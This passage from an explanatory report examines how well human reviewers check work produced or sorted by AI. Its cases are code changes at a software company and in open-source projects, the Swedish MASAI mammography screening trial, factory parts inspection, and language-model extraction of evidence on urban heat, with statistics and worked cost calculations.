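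The number of changes that received a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, because there were so many more changes. But the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The company's records can't show whether reviewers read those changes carefully before approving them.

AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

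Individual developers' use of AI accounts for only part of the doubling. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to this use. They treat the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit its AI spending and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. The rate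 fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents, though only about half of their changes were reviewed even in early 2024, before these agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved AI-assisted changes from developers with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Familiarity with the code therefore doesn't explain who gets less scrutiny when AI is used. For changes made without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

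The Decoder reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that developers then review it. According to Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. The share that people approved may be higher or lower, because an engineer can steer a change by describing the task at the start and never read the result, and a person can approve a change that an agent made without help.

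Large changes make approval harder. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, describes an enormous pull request that followed days of work on one feature, and says the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Splitting a large change into parts that a person can understand may raise the reviewer's detection rate more than requiring a second signature would.

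### What the share of reverted changes leaves out

Despite the thinner human review, the share of changes that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly at the company. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but several kinds of harm would not show up in the revert rate.

A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. If other code already depends on the change, developers will usually write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues had no records that could show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults that developers finally had time for or new ones that AI had introduced. They did find that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change.

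Some faults also take longer than two weeks to appear. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands becomes a problem only when someone has to change it.

Finally, the number of faulty changes can grow even if the share that is reverted stays constant. If a team reverts 1% of its changes, 10 faulty changes have reached the shared code after 1,000 changes, and 20 after 2,000. Customers who suffer outages care about the number. To find out whether lighter review is safe, a company would therefore also need to count incidents and their cost, and have experts look for faults in a random sample of merged changes, including those that no person reviewed.

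Approving code can't prevent every failure that involves AI. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages, and news reports said that senior engineers would now have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false, so they are not evidence that companies are restoring human approval. Amazon confirms that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. If so, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to any of them. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. Releasing changes in stages can help limit the impact of such mistakes.

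### One reader or two in breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer. Even with two readers, many cancers go undetected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

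Cancers that screening does not find may appear as "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next planned screening. They tend to be aggressive. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that not all of them result from human error, because some grow quickly after the scan and others are invisible on a mammogram.

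The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which scans need two readers. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, but it could not by itself clear a woman or recall her for more tests.

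The researchers published the trial's results in stages. The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The next table gives the later results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises them, and Gommers and colleagues report them in more detail in the trial's 2026 *Lancet* paper.

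| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared. It was about 98.5% in both groups, or about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

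The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but did not establish whether it was better.

It is also unclear how much the additional cancers matter. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred. The other 1.2 would presumably have appeared at a later screening or never caused illness. Detecting cancers that would never have caused illness is called overdiagnosis, and treating them harms women for no benefit. According to the European position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not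 reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds could help settle the question.

MASAI reduced the number of readings by 44% while keeping people in every decision. If all scans would otherwise get two readers and only a share h still does, readings fall by (1 − h)/2, so the 44% reduction implies that about 12% of scans had a second reader. Readers found about 5.7 cancers per 1,000 readings with AI, compared with 2.5 without it.

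Sorting scans by score also makes cancer more common in the high-scoring group and rarer in the other. In a Norwegian study of the same software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the version that MASAI used gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same share applied in Sweden, about one in 20 scans with a score of 10 would contain a cancer that readers found, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the two readers of a high-scoring scan may be less likely to miss a cancer. The single reader of a low-scoring scan may be more likely to miss one, and may also relax on seeing the score.

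Removing a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the improvement must have come from the information the software gave the readers. But the trial changed the staffing and the information at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that copied the staffing rule but hid the scores and other support from its radiologists should not expect the same results.

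Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists made their own judgements without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement detected more cancers than two radiologists alone, but it still requires a second radiologist to read the scans.

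Changing the software also changes who gets a second reader. In the Norwegian study, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the scans of women who later had interval cancers.

### How much factory inspectors miss

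Factory inspectors face a similar task, since they look at many good items to find a few bad ones. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little better than the industry average of about 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable parts.

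If 1% of 10,000 parts were defective, inspectors with these rates would catch 85 of the 100 bad parts and throw away 3,465 good ones. That much waste might be tolerable for nuclear weapon parts but would ruin a manufacturer of plastic cups. See found that using the inspectors' confidence to choose parts for further inspection was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

A factory can compare a camera system with its inspectors more easily than a platform can compare moderators with a model. It can send the same parts past both and settle disagreements with a precise measuring instrument. The comparison should include the camera and inspector working together. Suppose a camera catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of good parts, and an inspector with See's rates rechecks only the parts it flags:

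| Arrangement for 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective | Defects caught | Good parts rejected | Parts a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 85 | 3,465 | 10,000 |
| Camera alone | 95 | 990 | 0 |
| Inspector rechecks what the camera flags | about 81 | about 347 | 1,085 |

The recheck saves 643 good parts but lets through about 14 defects that the camera had caught. Leaving wages aside, it is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs less than about 45 times as much as a wasted part. For a brake component, the factory should not let the inspector overrule the camera's rejections. The figures for the camera and inspector combined assume that their mistakes are independent.

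### Using corrections to improve the process

In these examples, a reviewer's correction changes only the item under review. A correction is more useful if it also improves later items. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, used a language model to extract evidence from 577 publications about the heat that buildings, vehicles and people release in cities. Reviewers with relevant expertise saw the full text of each paper beside the extracted information and could endorse, modify or reject it. Of their 959 decisions on sections of the extracted records, 627 (65%) were to modify or reject.

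That 65% is not the model's error rate, because the researchers tightened their definition of acceptable evidence as they went along. The model could follow its instructions and still produce an extraction that failed the newer standard. A modification could also be anything from a small addition to the correction of a wrong number. But the figure does show that reviewers used their power to disagree, which Cigna's doctors apparently did not.

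The researchers then used the corrections to rewrite the model's instructions. One reviewer noticed that the model had recorded a value for how much a city warmed per unit of released heat even when a paper described the warming effect of urban growth in general. The team added criteria to the prompt for deciding when a paper had isolated the effect of heat release, and applied them to later extractions. After another correction, the team added a required field for whether a paper had made its own estimate of the heat or taken the figure from earlier work.

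This gives review a benefit that the earlier cost formula leaves out. If a correction lowers the error rate by Δp on the N items still to come, it saves a further

N × Δp × L

For example, if a review leads to a new instruction that prevents errors in 2% of the 400 remaining papers, and each error costs $20, the instruction saves $160. A ten-minute review at $30 an hour costs $5. Early reviews can therefore be worth doing even when the errors they catch directly would not justify their cost. This benefit shrinks as fewer papers remain, and it is zero if nobody reads the corrections.

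Turning reviewers' corrections into instructions for the model also has risks. If a reviewer misunderstands one paper, an instruction based on that mistake can make hundreds of records wrong instead of one. A new instruction may also break extractions that were right before, so it needs the same test on past cases as a new model version. If the team used those cases to write the instruction, it needs a fresh sample to estimate the new error rate fairly.

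Li and colleagues limited the damage by saving every version of the prompt with its results. When an early prompt set too loose a standard for evidence of a feedback effect, they could identify the affected papers and redo the extraction. A person made the project's most consequential unnoticed error, miscalculating a summary statistic that stayed wrong for months. The saved versions also let the team trace that mistake.

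The model also screened titles and abstracts to decide which papers belonged in the project, without a person checking every decision. The researchers checked 90 of its high-confidence rejections and found none that should have been included, which put the error rate for such rejections below about 4%. That may be good enough for a review that doesn't aim to cover every publication. In a medical review, however, one missing trial could change the conclusion, and a 4% error rate across 2,000 rejections could mean 80 missing papers.

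The most important numbers were checked much more thoroughly. The model's extraction and the first human review produced 129 candidate values for how strongly temperature responds to released heat. After a check by a language model, another by an independent reviewer and a final human check, 79 estimates remained.

### How the settings differ

All these reviewers compare an item with a standard, but the standards come from different sources, and the errors become apparent at different times.

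| | Who or what sets the standard | When an error shows | Whether someone can undo it | Whether the reviewer can judge from what they see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | The development team, partly through its tests | Within minutes, or years later | Usually the code, but not always its effects | Partly, because a fault may depend on files outside the change |
| Mammogram | The disease, which a biopsy or later diagnosis confirms | Soon for a false alarm, up to the next screening or later for a missed cancer | Further tests end a false alarm, but nobody can recover lost time | Not if the cancer is invisible on the scan |
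| Factory part | The design engineers | At assembly, or when the part fails in use | Easily before sale, expensively by recall afterwards | For surface defects, but not for hidden cracks |
| Extracted evidence | The researchers, who may revise it | When someone returns to the source, perhaps never | Yes, if the team has kept its records | Usually, with the full paper alongside |

A reviewer's disagreement means different things depending on where the standard comes from. A radiologist who disagrees with the software is right or wrong about something in the woman's body, regardless of the hospital's rules. A researcher who rejects an extraction may instead have found a gap in the extraction rules. Counting that rejection as a model error would overstate p, and replacing the model would not fix the rules.

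When errors take a long time to appear, it is hard to know whether the current system works. Researchers must wait for the interval between screenings to pass before they can count interval cancers, and by then the supplier may have released a new version of the software. The Norwegian study avoided this wait by running both versions on old scans from women whose later diagnoses were already known. Software teams can similarly test a new reviewing model on past faults that reached customers. These tests measure how the software performs alone, but a trial with people is still needed to measure how a radiologist or programmer will respond to its advice.
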